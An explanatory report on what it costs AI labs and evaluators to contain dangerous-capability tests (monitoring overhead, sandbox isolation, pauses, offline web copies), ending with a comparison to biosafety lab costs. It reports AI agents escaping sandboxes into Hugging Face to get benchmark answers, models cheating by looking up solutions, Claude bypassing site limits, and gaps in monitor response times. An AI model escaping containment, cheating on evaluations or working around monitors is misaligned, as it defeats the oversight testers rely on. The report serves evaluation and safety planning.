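A lab that had contained its tests properly would not have needed most of these investigations. A calculation of net cost should therefore count them with the damage from an accident. Counting them as a cost of containment would make containment look more expensive when it fails. The exception is a routine search of old records, which a careful lab might run anyway.

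### How much of this belongs to evaluations?

The pauses at AISI and Anthropic's pause in cyber evaluations clearly interrupted evaluations. Anthropic's halt to some RL environments, OpenAI's two-week pause and its postponed RL run interrupted training. OpenAI's July stop on tool-using runs and its September suspension interrupted both, but the leak that led to the September suspension began in a training environment, not in an evaluation.

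Adding all the pauses together can easily double the time that containing evaluations appears to have taken. If Anthropic's "several weeks" without higher-risk RL environments were three, the total would be 12.5 weeks, including the four-week freeze in April and the evaluation pause of five and a half weeks. Less than half of that total concerns evaluations. The two summer pauses also probably overlapped, in which case the total counts some calendar weeks twice.

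Sorting stoppages by the work that stopped doesn't show what caused them. One could attribute OpenAI's summer training pause to poor containment of evaluations, since the break-in at Hugging Face started in one. But OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Fortune reports, and described them as part of a broader tightening of standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

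Some of the delay would have come even if no agent had reached Hugging Face. OpenAI had found that Astra, then unreleased and not involved in the break-in, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the policy required OpenAI to slow development of such a model until it had the right safeguards.

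The timing suggests that the break-in played a somewhat larger part in the halt than OpenAI's statement implies. Condon dates the halt to July, before OpenAI made its determination about Astra on 7 August. But he may mean the stop on tool-using runs, which came first, and OpenAI had preliminary evidence about Astra before August.

If either the break-in or Astra alone would have led OpenAI to pause for two weeks, asking what would have happened without one of them doesn't show how much of the delay it caused. OpenAI would still have paused because of the other, so this test attributes none of the two lost weeks to either. Anything from none of the pause to all of it could reasonably be attributed to the failed evaluation.

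The length of a pause also says little about its size. A rough measure of the loss is

lost work = length of pause × share of the lab's work that stopped × share of that capacity left without other use.

If a two-week pause stops training that uses 30 percent of a lab's computing power, and the lab finds other useful work for half of that power, it loses 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.3 weeks of its total output, or about two days. OpenAI ran smaller training experiments while its largest run was on hold, so some of its capacity stayed in use. None of the three organisations has published the shares needed to make this calculation for its own pauses.

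Engineering work is the hardest part to divide between training and evaluation, because both use the same sandboxes and network controls. Once a lab has built an offline environment for training, extending it to evaluations takes comparatively little work, and only that extension counts as additional work for containing evaluations. An evaluator that trains no models must build the whole environment for evaluations alone. AISI's nine weeks are therefore a better guide to how long a retrofit would take for a specialist tester than for a large developer.

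## What does strong containment cost to run?

Once a tester has built strong containment, the best-documented recurring cost is monitoring. OpenAI puts it at roughly 20 percent of the computing power monitored, or $10,000 for tests that use $50,000 of computing. Stronger sandboxes usually add much less. Staff time is the least documented cost and can easily be the largest, especially for a small evaluator.

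### What a run costs before containment

Converting a percentage into dollars requires a price per run, and published prices range from under $1 to over $100. Most of that is the provider's charge for tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

Short tasks are cheap to run. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of those benchmarks at roughly $800. Small security tasks can be just as cheap. *SecProbe* (2026) budgets about $5,000 for 6,354 runs on software vulnerabilities, or 79 cents each.

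Harder tasks cost more because the agent works longer. In *AutoformBench* (2026), nine recent models translated advanced mathematics into a form that a computer can check, at an average of $41 a run. Failed runs cost about $57 each and successful ones about $28, probably because a stuck agent keeps trying until it reaches a limit. A dangerous capability evaluation is meant to find the hardest tasks a model can do, so it will include many expensive failures.

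In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published the most useful prices for cyber tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

Those averages are probably too low for the strongest current models on the longest tasks. One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens, and the newest models keep improving on other cyber tasks beyond 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes five attempts at The Last Ones with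 budgets of up to 100 million tokens each.

At 100 million tokens, such an attempt would now cost roughly $450. This is based on the rate in *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of how agents handle conflicts with one another while using computers, which estimates that GPT-6 Astra used 663 million tokens at a cost of $3,003, or about $4.50 per million. The attempt could cost closer to $100 if almost all the tokens were text the model had read before, since OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for that text.

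Prices per token may fall, but longer tasks raise the cost of each attempt because they use more tokens. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, both on its own cyber tasks and on METR's software tasks. An agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. At $4.50 per million tokens, a single attempt that used a billion tokens would cost $4,500.

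### Monitoring

If a tester makes 1,000 runs at $50 each, the runs cost $50,000. A monitoring overhead of 20 percent adds $10,000, not counting staff time. The table applies the same 20 percent to the published prices.

| Kind of test | Computing cost per run | Monitoring cost for 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Small security tasks (*SecProbe*) | $0.79 | $160 |
| Short general tasks (Kapoor and colleagues) | $1.84 | $370 |
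| Cyber tasks, up to 50 million tokens (AISI) | $10 | $2,000 |
| Advanced mathematics (*AutoformBench*) | $41 | $8,200 |
| Worked example | $50 | $10,000 |
| 100 million tokens at the GPT-6 Astra rate above | $450 | $90,000 |

The 20 percent figure is a single estimate, which OpenAI published without a breakdown in August 2026, when the system was new. It covers only computing power, not the people who answer alerts or the engineers who maintain the system. Applying it to another organisation's bill assumes that monitoring costs the same relative to running the model, which may not be true for a tester who pays list prices.

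OpenAI adds that the cost "varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads". The design of the system suggests why. Cheap automated checks cover everything the model does, and anything suspicious goes to more thorough and more expensive reviewers. The overhead is therefore roughly

overhead = cost of basic checks + share of work sent for review × cost of a review,

with both costs measured relative to the work being monitored. If basic checks cost 5 percent, a review costs one and a half times as much as the work it examines, and 10 percent of the work goes to review, the overhead is 20 percent. If 40 percent of the work goes to review, it is 65 percent. (These shares are invented.) A cyber test could easily be at the expensive end, because the agent is supposed to attack things and much of what it does looks suspicious. A monitor that knows which targets belong to the exercise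 can avoid some of those reviews, and Anthropic asks its outside testers to give their monitors that information.

Anthropic's practices for outside testers allow a cheaper kind of monitor, based on fixed rules, that uses hardly any computing power. Rules can reliably catch a connection to a forbidden address, but they are much worse at recognising harmful use of a permitted one. They may cover most of what matters in a test with no internet connection.

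The overhead also applies only to the work that is monitored. OpenAI requires monitoring for training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing this represents. If the share were 30 percent, monitoring would add 6 percent to the company's total computing. A specialist evaluator that monitors every run needs the full 20 percent more computing. OpenAI told reporters that it would not pass the cost on to customers, so the money has to come from elsewhere in its budget.

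An evaluator with a fixed budget may have to collect less evidence to cover the cost of containment. If monitoring raises the price of a run from $50 to $60, a $50,000 budget covers 833 runs instead of 1,000. That widens the margin of error on a success rate by about 10 percent, which is tolerable. Cutting the token limit to save money would weaken the evidence more. AISI says that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million.

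A better way to save money may be to stop runs once their outcome can be predicted. *EarlyEval* (2026) presents a method that predicts from a run's early steps whether it will succeed. On three sets of coding and tool-use tasks, stopping runs this way substantially reduced token use while largely preserving the agents' scores and rankings. It would be riskier in a cyber test, because about 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only after 10 million tokens or more, and those late successes matter most to a tester looking for dangerous skills.

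### The people who answer alerts

OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting concerning activity, and the three teams it pages then have 30 minutes to clear the alert. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour before anyone stops it. Shortening that time would require faster checks or people watching continuously.

Answering the alerts takes fairly little time. If 2 percent of 1,000 runs set off a false alarm, and one person from each of three teams spends half an hour on each alarm, the total is 30 staff hours, or $3,000 at $100 an hour.

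Keeping people on call costs more. If 1,000 ten-hour runs are done 50 at a time, they take 200 hours, or just over eight days around the clock. Keeping three people on call throughout takes 600 staff hours. Even at a quarter of normal pay, or $25 an hour, that costs $15,000, which is more than the computing power for monitoring. The wages and alarm rate are made up, and OpenAI has published neither figure for its own system.

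Running more tests at once lowers this cost. With 500 runs in parallel, the set takes 20 hours and the on-call bill falls to $1,500. Kapoor and colleagues cut their evaluations from weeks to hours by spreading them over hundreds of virtual machines. But if the containment has a flaw, ten times as many agents can find it before anyone reacts. A tester could reasonably watch a small batch closely before running the rest in parallel.

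### Isolation

The cost of a stronger sandbox depends mainly on how much of the operating system each run has to itself. *SideKernel* (2026) lists containers, full virtual machines, and lightweight virtual machines, or microVMs, which run only a minimal system. The program gVisor falls between containers and virtual machines. It intercepts and handles requests that a container would otherwise send to the kernel, the shared core of the host's operating system.

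The differences in starting time are small in absolute terms. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measured 0.57 seconds for an ordinary Docker container and 0.68 seconds for gVisor. Two systems based on lightweight virtual machines, Kata Containers and Firecracker, took 1.9 and 2.4 seconds. *Tracekit Box* (2026) reports a time in the low hundreds of milliseconds for Firecracker, but it counts only the time to boot the virtual machine. The 2.4-second figure also includes starting a container inside the machine, so it is closer to what a tester would experience.

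Using Firecracker instead of Docker would therefore add about 1.8 seconds to each run, or half an hour of machine time over 1,000 runs. If every command gets a fresh sandbox, an agent that issues 500 commands would spend 20 minutes of each run waiting for Firecracker to start. *Sandlock* (2026) raises this objection to using containers and lightweight virtual machines for commands that may last only 50 milliseconds. Most evaluations can avoid the repeated startups by keeping one sandbox for the whole run.

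Stronger isolation can also slow the work inside the sandbox. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare, found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20 to 40 percent slower. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so the connection delay was at most about 1 percent of a step. Memory-heavy tasks may slow down more. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) found that gVisor had lower memory performance from the start, while Firecracker was slower just after starting but was not slowed by other workloads on the same machine. This is useful in tests with a time limit, where such slowdowns could change the score.

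Full virtual machines mainly use memory and storage. *MacAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on macOS, in a separate virtual machine for each task. Each machine uses 4 gigabytes of memory, and up to seven fit on a host with 64 gigabytes. Copying the whole 52-gigabyte disk took about five minutes per task. Having the machines read from one shared base copy and store only their own changes cut the startup time to under 30 seconds and the storage to about 1 gigabyte per machine.

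At seven virtual machines per host, 1,000 ten-hour runs take about 1,430 host-hours, which cost $1,430 if a host rents for $1 an hour. If the same host could fit twice as many containers, choosing virtual machines adds about $715, or 1.4 percent of the $50,000 spent on the model. A cyber range with ten machines per run would multiply both hosting figures by ten. But some of those machines would be virtual machines anyway, because the test is supposed to imitate a real network, so hosting them is not a containment cost.

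None of these measurements covers separate hardware, where a test runs on computers that do nothing else. Such computers need not run slower, so their main extra cost is idle time. If a tester uses them a quarter of the time, each hour of use costs four times as much, and the $1,430 becomes $5,720. The tester also needs someone to maintain the computers.

These figures show that isolation usually costs little compared with the model, but they aren't enough to predict a particular bill. *Goldilocks Isolation* was written to present a rival system, and other papers measured different hardware and workloads. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026), a review of earlier comparisons, finds that containers usually start faster and use less memory than virtual machines, but warns that storage, networking and processor settings all change the result.

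### Preparing each test

No one has published what the checks before a run cost. Anthropic asks for a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, with the access keys stored elsewhere. A program can do much of the checking by trying a list of connections that should fail, but a person still has to choose the connections and decide what to do if one works.

Testing whether a model can escape the sandbox costs more, because the model has to try to escape while someone watches. Suppose the model makes 50 attempts at $50 each, and a person supervises for 20 hours at $100 an hour. The test then costs $4,500, nearly half as much as monitoring the 1,000 runs that follow. It also has to be repeated for each new model, since a stronger model may escape a sandbox that contained an earlier one.

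Confirming that a task can be solved may save money. In *AutoformBench*, the 59 tasks that none of the nine models solved used almost $30,000, or 24 percent of all spending. Those tasks may just be hard, but a task made impossible by mistake would waste money the same way. At $57 per failed run, 200 attempts at a broken task would cost $11,400, enough for 114 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour.

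For an ordinary range, an expert can carry out the intended attack once, record it as a script, and replay the script whenever the range changes. The first pass might take about 20 hours on a range like The Last Ones. This method does not work for Zero Energy because AISI planted no route into it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt there, and AISI could not have determined from those failures alone whether the range was impossible or just too hard for that model. The two newer models' successes showed that the range could be solved.

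When models complete a tester's hardest test within months, the tester has to keep building new ones and checking each of them. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, and by December AISI also needed a test harder than Zero Energy. Automation helps with small tasks. *SecProbe* builds one for about 64 cents in model fees, including a limited number of automatic repairs. No comparable price exists for a whole simulated network.

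A sealed test also needs offline copies of whatever the agent would otherwise download. For software, the simplest approach is to put the packages into the base image, the stored copy from which each sandbox starts. This can slow startup. *Readie* (2026) attributes long startup times to loading packages and data, and reduces them by saving sandboxes with the packages already in memory. Putting packages in the base image also removes the need for a shared package store like the one through which OpenAI's agents escaped. Someone still has to choose, check and update the packages, and an agent that needs a missing one will fail for a reason unrelated to its skill.

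Web pages are harder to copy, but searching a stored collection is not especially expensive. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to agents, runs its local search on one graphics processor and calls the infrastructure cost modest compared with the cost of the agent runs. A run costs about $50 with one of its models and $150 with another. If a suitable processor rents for $3 an hour, running one for 30 days costs $2,160, which can be spread across many runs. The larger expense is probably the staff time to decide which pages an attacker would want.

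### Why small evaluators pay more per run

Monitoring by computer grows with the number of runs, but much of the other work does not. A tester needs roughly the same package collection, network rules and shutdown procedure for 1,000 runs as for 100,000. The cost of a run is

cost per run = fixed yearly cost ÷ runs per year + variable cost per run.

Suppose the fixed work costs $200,000 a year. A developer that makes 100,000 runs a year pays $2 per run for that work. An evaluator that makes 2,000 runs pays $100 per run, twice the $50 price of the run itself. Monitoring adds $10 per run for both.

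On-call staffing widens the difference between large and small organizations. Covering one post around the clock takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, even before allowing for holidays and illness. A large developer already has security staff working at night and can add evaluations to their duties. A group of 20 would need more than a fifth of its staff for that post, so it might reasonably run its riskiest tests only during working hours and accept slower results.

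Official expectations are the same for small organisations as for large ones. The Australian guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, includes small and medium businesses in its audience and calls on testers to model possible threats. Anthropic's practices also apply to outside testers of every size. An evaluator that needs internet access for a test must also work out with Anthropic whether it can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. This takes staff time even if the evaluator does only a few runs.

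In its March work with Irregular, AISI wrote that larger token budgets "will make cyber evaluations increasingly resource-intensive", and that evaluators would need environments for long, stable sessions and tools for choosing a budget. The statement covers evaluators of every size, but small evaluators have fewer runs over which to spread the cost of those environments and tools.

Shared tools can remove part of the fixed cost. Setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before Kapoor and colleagues built their common testing software, and took hours afterwards. They describe building the system that manages the virtual machines as "a significant engineering project", which others can now avoid repeating. AISI's free sandboxing tools also reduce the work of setting up isolation, with versions for single machines, clusters and full virtual machines. AISI still expects senior staff and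 technical leads to decide case by case which protection an evaluation needs.

Monitoring software is at an earlier stage. METR, a non-profit evaluator, built its own basic monitor that can block individual actions. *Implementing and Evaluating a Basic Per-Action Monitor for Safer Evals* (Haskins, Saurous and colleagues, 2026) describes it. If every small evaluator built its own, each would pay for similar engineering. A common monitor would be cheaper but would have the same drawback as Irregular's shared test environments.

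## What can a sealed test no longer measure?

A sealed test can understate what a model can do, because a real attacker has the internet, current software and live targets. Nobody knows how large the understatement is. In the closest published comparison, internet access nearly doubled an agent's score, but the agent could have made the whole gain by looking up the answers.

### The case for open access

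AISI gave its agents internet access because a capable attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. After its incidents, Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds against the risks.

Internet access probably matters most when the useful information is new. Suppose a company's server has a flaw that researchers disclosed last week. An attacker could find the announcement, and perhaps working attack code, in minutes. A sealed model that finished training months ago would have to rediscover the flaw, which is much harder.

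The reply is that testers can copy most of what an attacker needs into a sealed test. Many hacking tools are public programs that fit on a disk, so testers can give them to an agent without an open connection. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that he was most surprised by the lack of any network sandboxing in AISI's incident.

Copying works well for tools and documents, and much less well for anything that has to respond.

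| What an attacker uses | Offline substitute | What the substitute leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public hacking tools | Copies stored in the test environment | Tools that nobody thought to include |
| Manuals, forums and search | A stored copy of web pages | Missing pages, and changes since the copy |
| News of recent flaws | A regularly updated archive | Flaws disclosed after the last update |
| Email accounts and rented servers | Simulated services | Real sign-up checks and fraud controls |
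| Company networks | A replica, or the tester's own systems | The variety of real networks |
| People to deceive | Volunteers, or another model | The reactions of people who suspect nothing |

A well-run open test would also leave the gaps in the last two rows, which look like the worst. A tester has no right to let a model break into a stranger's network or deceive a stranger, so the test would have to forbid those actions. Sealing therefore loses less when measured against a lawful open test than against a real attack.

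A tester can also use its own systems as a realistic target. AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in its staging environment, a working copy of its systems with the same defences as the live version. Every model found something worth fixing, and the test put no outsider at risk.

### Two substitutes for the internet

According to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's most advanced models now browse and search a cached copy of the web during training. *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the live internet* (Ammon News, 2026) reports that the company also uses simulated versions of the internet. OpenAI says its strengthened containment covers both training and evaluation. Anthropic had cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations two weeks earlier, on 9 October.

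Offline web search for ChatGPT, a similar OpenAI product, suggests what a stored copy lacks. It can open a given address only if the page is already in OpenAI's index or cache, as Search Engine Roundtable explains, and the content can be outdated or incomplete. The copy that OpenAI uses for training may be larger and fresher, but any copy leaves out some pages and any changes made after it was saved.

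A stored web page also can't receive anything the model submits. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use. Using stored pages prevents that harm, but the tester no longer learns whether the model would have caused it. Simulated sites can accept forms, but someone has to build each site.

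A copy of the web has some advantages over the live web for measurement. Testers can delete pages that contain the answers. They can also give every model the same pages, so a later model can't score higher just because the web has gained useful information since earlier tests.

AISI made a narrower change and now requires a justification for each grant of internet access. Without an open connection, an agent has to get its tools from local copies or from the few addresses that AISI allows. That works for a cyber range, where an agent needs tools more than reading material. But finding the right tool among thousands is part of an attacker's skill, and an agent given a toolkit skips that step. Local tools could therefore raise or lower a score, depending on how well the tester chose them.

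Even OpenAI's offline arrangement isn't completely sealed. Constantin reports that tests still need some outside connections to run and to let staff watch them.

### When the model finds the answer online

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers built a second version of an existing hacking agent, D-CIPHER, that could search the web. They ran both versions on three older models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) against 180 problems from past capture-the-flag competitions. The original solved 12.59 percent and the web version 24.07 percent.

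With three models and 180 problems, those rates come to 68 and 130 solutions out of 540, a difference of 62. The logs of the web version contained 71 attempts at cheating. In 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it used a published write-up. In one case it installed the benchmark's own software package, which gave access to every answer. Cheating could therefore account for the entire gain, although some attempts may have been repeats or involved problems the agent could have solved anyway.

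The comparison also mixes the effect of web access with the effect of the prompt, and would do so even without any cheating. The web version had an extra prompt that enabled searching, and that version began every problem with a search.

Closing the connection doesn't remove answers that a model remembers from training. When Lee and colleagues told the original agent not to use prior knowledge of the problem, its solutions on two of the models fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. Some of the lost solutions probably came from memory, but the instruction may also have discouraged the agent from using legitimate knowledge. Agents solved 6.3 percent of fresh problems from five live competitions and 14.4 percent of the old ones, though the fresh problems may have been harder.

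CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, calls this problem solution contamination, meaning that the agent solves a task with information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. In 2025 CAISI searched its own logs and found that models had looked up flags and walkthroughs for Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. In a coding test, it had also given agents internet access so that they could install necessary software, and OpenAI's o3 used that access to read later versions of the code that already contained the fix.

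CAISI's rates were much lower, with such lookups producing successful solutions in at least 0.3 percent of the Cybench logs and 0.1 percent of the coding logs. CAISI was analysing ordinary evaluations, whereas Lee and colleagues had built their agent to search first, which probably explains much of the gap. The low average is not very reassuring for newer models, because the only models CAISI caught solving Cybench challenges this way were o3 and GPT-5, which were among the most capable it had tested, and GPT-5 succeeded more often.

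By July 2026, AISI had tested five frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. CyberScoop notes that AISI's definition of cheating includes searching the internet for solutions, attacking unrelated systems and probing the evaluation software. A sealed network can prevent only some of this, and only if it stays sealed. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face to get the solution to their benchmark.

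A model can look up some kinds of information without spoiling the test result. A criminal who attacks a server with a known flaw will look for published attack code, so a model that finds the code is showing a relevant skill. A walkthrough for the exact target does spoil the result, because nobody publishes one for a company that hasn't been attacked yet. Testers who allow searching have to decide beforehand which kinds of information a real attacker would have, then read the transcripts to see what the model used.

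### An experiment that would isolate the effect

None of these studies distinguishes between using internet access to solve a task and using it to copy the answer. A better experiment would use new, unpublished tasks and give the same model the same token limit under three conditions: a sealed network with a fixed set of tools, the same network plus a cached web, and live access through a closely monitored gateway. The prompts would differ only in how they describe the available access. Reviewers who did not know the scores would check the transcripts for leaked answers.

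The difference between the first two conditions would show how much a cached web helps, and the difference between the last two would show what the cache still lacks. If the success rates were 30 and 40 percent, a tester would need about 360 runs per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That makes 1,080 runs across the three conditions, or $54,000 at $50 each. If the rates were 30 and 60 percent, about 40 runs per condition would be enough. Runs on the same task tend to have similar results, so the tester would also need many different tasks, and writing them would probably cost more than the computing.

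The live condition recreates the danger that led labs to close their networks. A tester could reduce that danger by choosing tasks that need only reading and downloads, but then the experiment would not cover attacks that use accounts or involve other people.

### Runs that a false alarm stops

Monitoring can distort a score even when it doesn't restrict the model's tools. In a cyber test, false alarms probably stop skilful attacks more often than failed ones, because a skilful attack gives a monitor more to flag. If they stopped runs at random instead, the tester would only lose a little data.

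Suppose 300 of 1,000 runs would succeed if left alone, but the monitor wrongly stops 60 of those and 14 of the other 700. If the tester counts stopped runs as failures, the measured success rate falls from 30 to 24 percent. Excluding the stopped runs raises it only to 26 percent (240 of 926).

The best remedy is to pause the run, save its state and resume it once a person has cleared the alarm. Anthropic's monitor for its evaluations ends the task instead, which is safer but loses the rest of the run. AISI's new monitoring can block a single action, so the run may continue, but the agent then has to work around an obstacle a real attacker would not face. Testers who can't resume a run can at least report a range. Counting all 74 stopped runs as successes gives 31 percent, so the true rate in this example lies between 24 and 31 percent.

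### Settings that look artificial

A model may also behave differently because it thinks the setting is fake. During Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 briefly considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it wasn't, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that certified its connections and partly because the system date was 2026. The authorities and the date were both real. A model in a sealed range with home-made certificates and invented companies has much better reasons to conclude that the setting is fake.

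A model's belief about whether its target is real can raise or lower its score. A model that thinks nothing is real may attack more freely than it would outside the test, which makes it look more dangerous. But Anthropic's research model stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real. Scoring this as a failure would miss the skill the model had already shown, which a criminal who got around its reluctance could still use. Making a test more realistic can therefore improve the evidence about a model's conduct while weakening the evidence about its ability. Anthropic cautions that its incidents were not a controlled comparison between models.

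Simulated networks can also be too easy to attack. AISI has said that its ranges are easier targets than many real systems because they lack active defenders and defensive tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Internet access would not fix this, but defenders can work inside a sealed range, and *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes the institute's efforts to build ranges with defensive tools. A sealed test can therefore overstate a model's chances against a well-defended company and understate what the model could do with better tools.

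### What an underestimate does to a release decision

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that evaluations set a lower bound on a model's capability. Success at a task proves that the model can do it, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, particularly if the model lacked something that its future users will have. A developer that chose weak safeguards because of a low score can tighten the filters later if the model runs on its own servers, but it can't take back published weights, the files needed to run the model.

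The underestimate matters only if it changes the decision. Suppose a lab applies its strictest safeguards to any model that succeeds in at least half of its runs. If a model scores 30 percent on a sealed network but would score 60 percent with realistic access, the lab chooses the wrong safeguards. If it would score 45 percent with realistic access, the lab still chooses correctly. A model that scores 70 percent on the sealed network gets the strictest safeguards anyway. Sealing existing tests may therefore lose little information about the strongest current models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest range in all 12 runs, so internet access could not have improved its score.

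In principle, the price of the lost information is

expected cost = chance that the gap causes a wrong decision × extra harm from that decision.

A 5 percent chance of $100 million in harm has an expected cost of $5 million, while a 0.5 percent chance of $10 million in harm has an expected cost of $50,000. Nobody knows which of these invented cases is closer to the truth, because the chance depends on a gap that no one has measured for current models, and the harm depends on who misuses the model and how well their targets defend themselves.

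A lab can more easily price a safety margin. It could apply its strictest safeguards once a model scores 25 percent on the sealed test, instead of 50. Some models would then get stricter safeguards than they need, leading to extra engineering, refused requests and lost customers. The lab can estimate those costs from its own records. It is hard to know whether a 25-point margin is wide enough, because that again depends on the unmeasured gap.

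## What does biosafety compliance cost laboratories?

Biology's cost records go back a long way but are patchy. In 2005 the US government estimated that its rules on the most dangerous human pathogens cost institutions $16 million a year in total. Its estimate for a single institution was $153,000 a year, which several universities thought far too low. A new laboratory at the highest biosafety level, BSL-4, costs well over $100 million. Research output also seemed to suffer. US anthrax funding produced 17 papers per million dollars before the rules tightened in 2002 and 3 afterwards, though a large increase in funding probably accounts for much of that fall.

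This spending covers both biosafety, which keeps pathogens from escaping by accident, and biosecurity, which keeps people from stealing or misusing them. A single purchase, such as a locked airtight room, often serves both purposes. Biosafety is the closer parallel to sandboxing an AI model.

### The buildings

The United States built many high-containment laboratories after the anthrax letters of 2001. The Government Accountability Office (GAO 2007) lists the awards made by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. In fiscal year 2003, the institute funded two universities to build national laboratories, which include BSL-4 space, and nine to build regional laboratories at BSL-3. The grants were about $120 million for each national laboratory and roughly $7 million to $21 million for each regional one. The institute funded four more regional laboratories in 2005.

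The grants did not cover the full cost. The national laboratory in Galveston, Texas, cost about $174 million and the one in Boston about $200 million. The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Kansas, which the government built to study livestock diseases, cost about $1.25 billion, partly because it has to hold cattle at BSL-4.

Much of the cost comes from controlling airflow. Fans in a BSL-3 laboratory draw air in from the corridor and discharge it outdoors instead of recirculating it. A BSL-4 laboratory also filters its exhaust, sterilises its liquid waste, and either supplies air to sealed suits or confines all work to gas-tight cabinets. Engineers install duplicate fans and backup power to keep air flowing in the right direction when a fan fails.

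A simple calculation shows why such a building is expensive to run even when nobody is doing experiments. Suppose a laboratory has 100 square metres of floor and a 3-metre ceiling, and replaces its air 12 times an hour. It must heat or cool 3,600 cubic metres of outside air every hour. Changing the temperature of that air by 15°C takes about 18 kilowatts, or nearly 160,000 kilowatt-hours over a year, which costs $19,000 at 12 cents each. An office of the same size that recirculated four-fifths of the same airflow would pay $3,800. (The dimensions and prices are invented, and the sum leaves out the fans, the filters and any heat recovery.)

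Maintenance is harder to budget for. GAO (2009) stressed the need to maintain high-containment facilities and monitor whether their physical infrastructure still works. Seals, filters and valves wear out, and staff must stop work and decontaminate the laboratory before technicians can reach many of them. A laboratory that closes for four weeks a year loses about 8 percent of its capacity, and this loss doesn't appear on maintenance invoices.

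GAO has also recommended national standards for designing, building and operating these laboratories, including provisions for long-term maintenance. Without such standards, it is hard to estimate one laboratory's running costs from another's.

At BSL-4, the building is the largest part of the cost of containment. A $174 million building paid off over 30 years at 4 percent interest costs roughly $10 million a year. If annual upkeep is another 3 percent of the construction price, the yearly total passes $15 million before laboratory supplies, or about $250,000 for each of 60 researchers. The interest rate, upkeep and head count are assumptions, but halving the upkeep would only reduce the total to about $12.7 million.

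Delays can add to the cost of compliance. Boston University finished its laboratory in 2008 but did not begin research in the BSL-4 rooms, the most expensive in the building, until 2018, after lawsuits and long permit reviews.

### How the rules grew

US law places special controls on the possession and use of certain pathogens and toxins, called select agents. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) traces the rules to 1995, when an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered three vials of plague bacteria by telephone from a culture collection. He had used a fraudulent letterhead to open his account, and no law prohibited him from having the bacteria. Congress responded in 1996, and from 1997 anyone who shipped or received a select agent had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

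A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any did not have to register, so when investigators of the 2001 anthrax letters asked CDC for a list of every laboratory with the bacterium, the list they got was probably incomplete. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended regulation from transfers to possession and use.

The new rules required an institution to:

- register its agents and name an official responsible for compliance;
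- submit everyone who needed access for a federal background check, called a security risk assessment;
- write plans for security, biosafety and emergencies;
- train staff, keep inventories and entry records, and admit inspectors.

Morse is well informed about this history but not neutral. He worked at CDC, which runs much of the programme, and co-chaired the committee that designed the original framework.

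### What the rules cost an institution

CDC published its first economic analysis of the new select agent rules with the interim rule of December 2002, as US agencies do for major rules. According to Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents*, CDC expected the rules to affect more than 1,500 institutions and to cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. The final rule, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), reports universities' responses and gives a revised total.

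| Who estimated | What the figure covers | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| CDC, 2002 | One institution, first year | $23,400 to $730,400 |
| CDC, 2002 | All institutions, per year | $41 million |
| CDC, figure that universities disputed | One institution, per year | $153,000 |
| Universities | One university or university system, first year | $1 million to $4 million |
| Universities | The same, each later year | Nearly $100,000 to $700,000 |
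| CDC, 2005 | All institutions, per year | $16 million |

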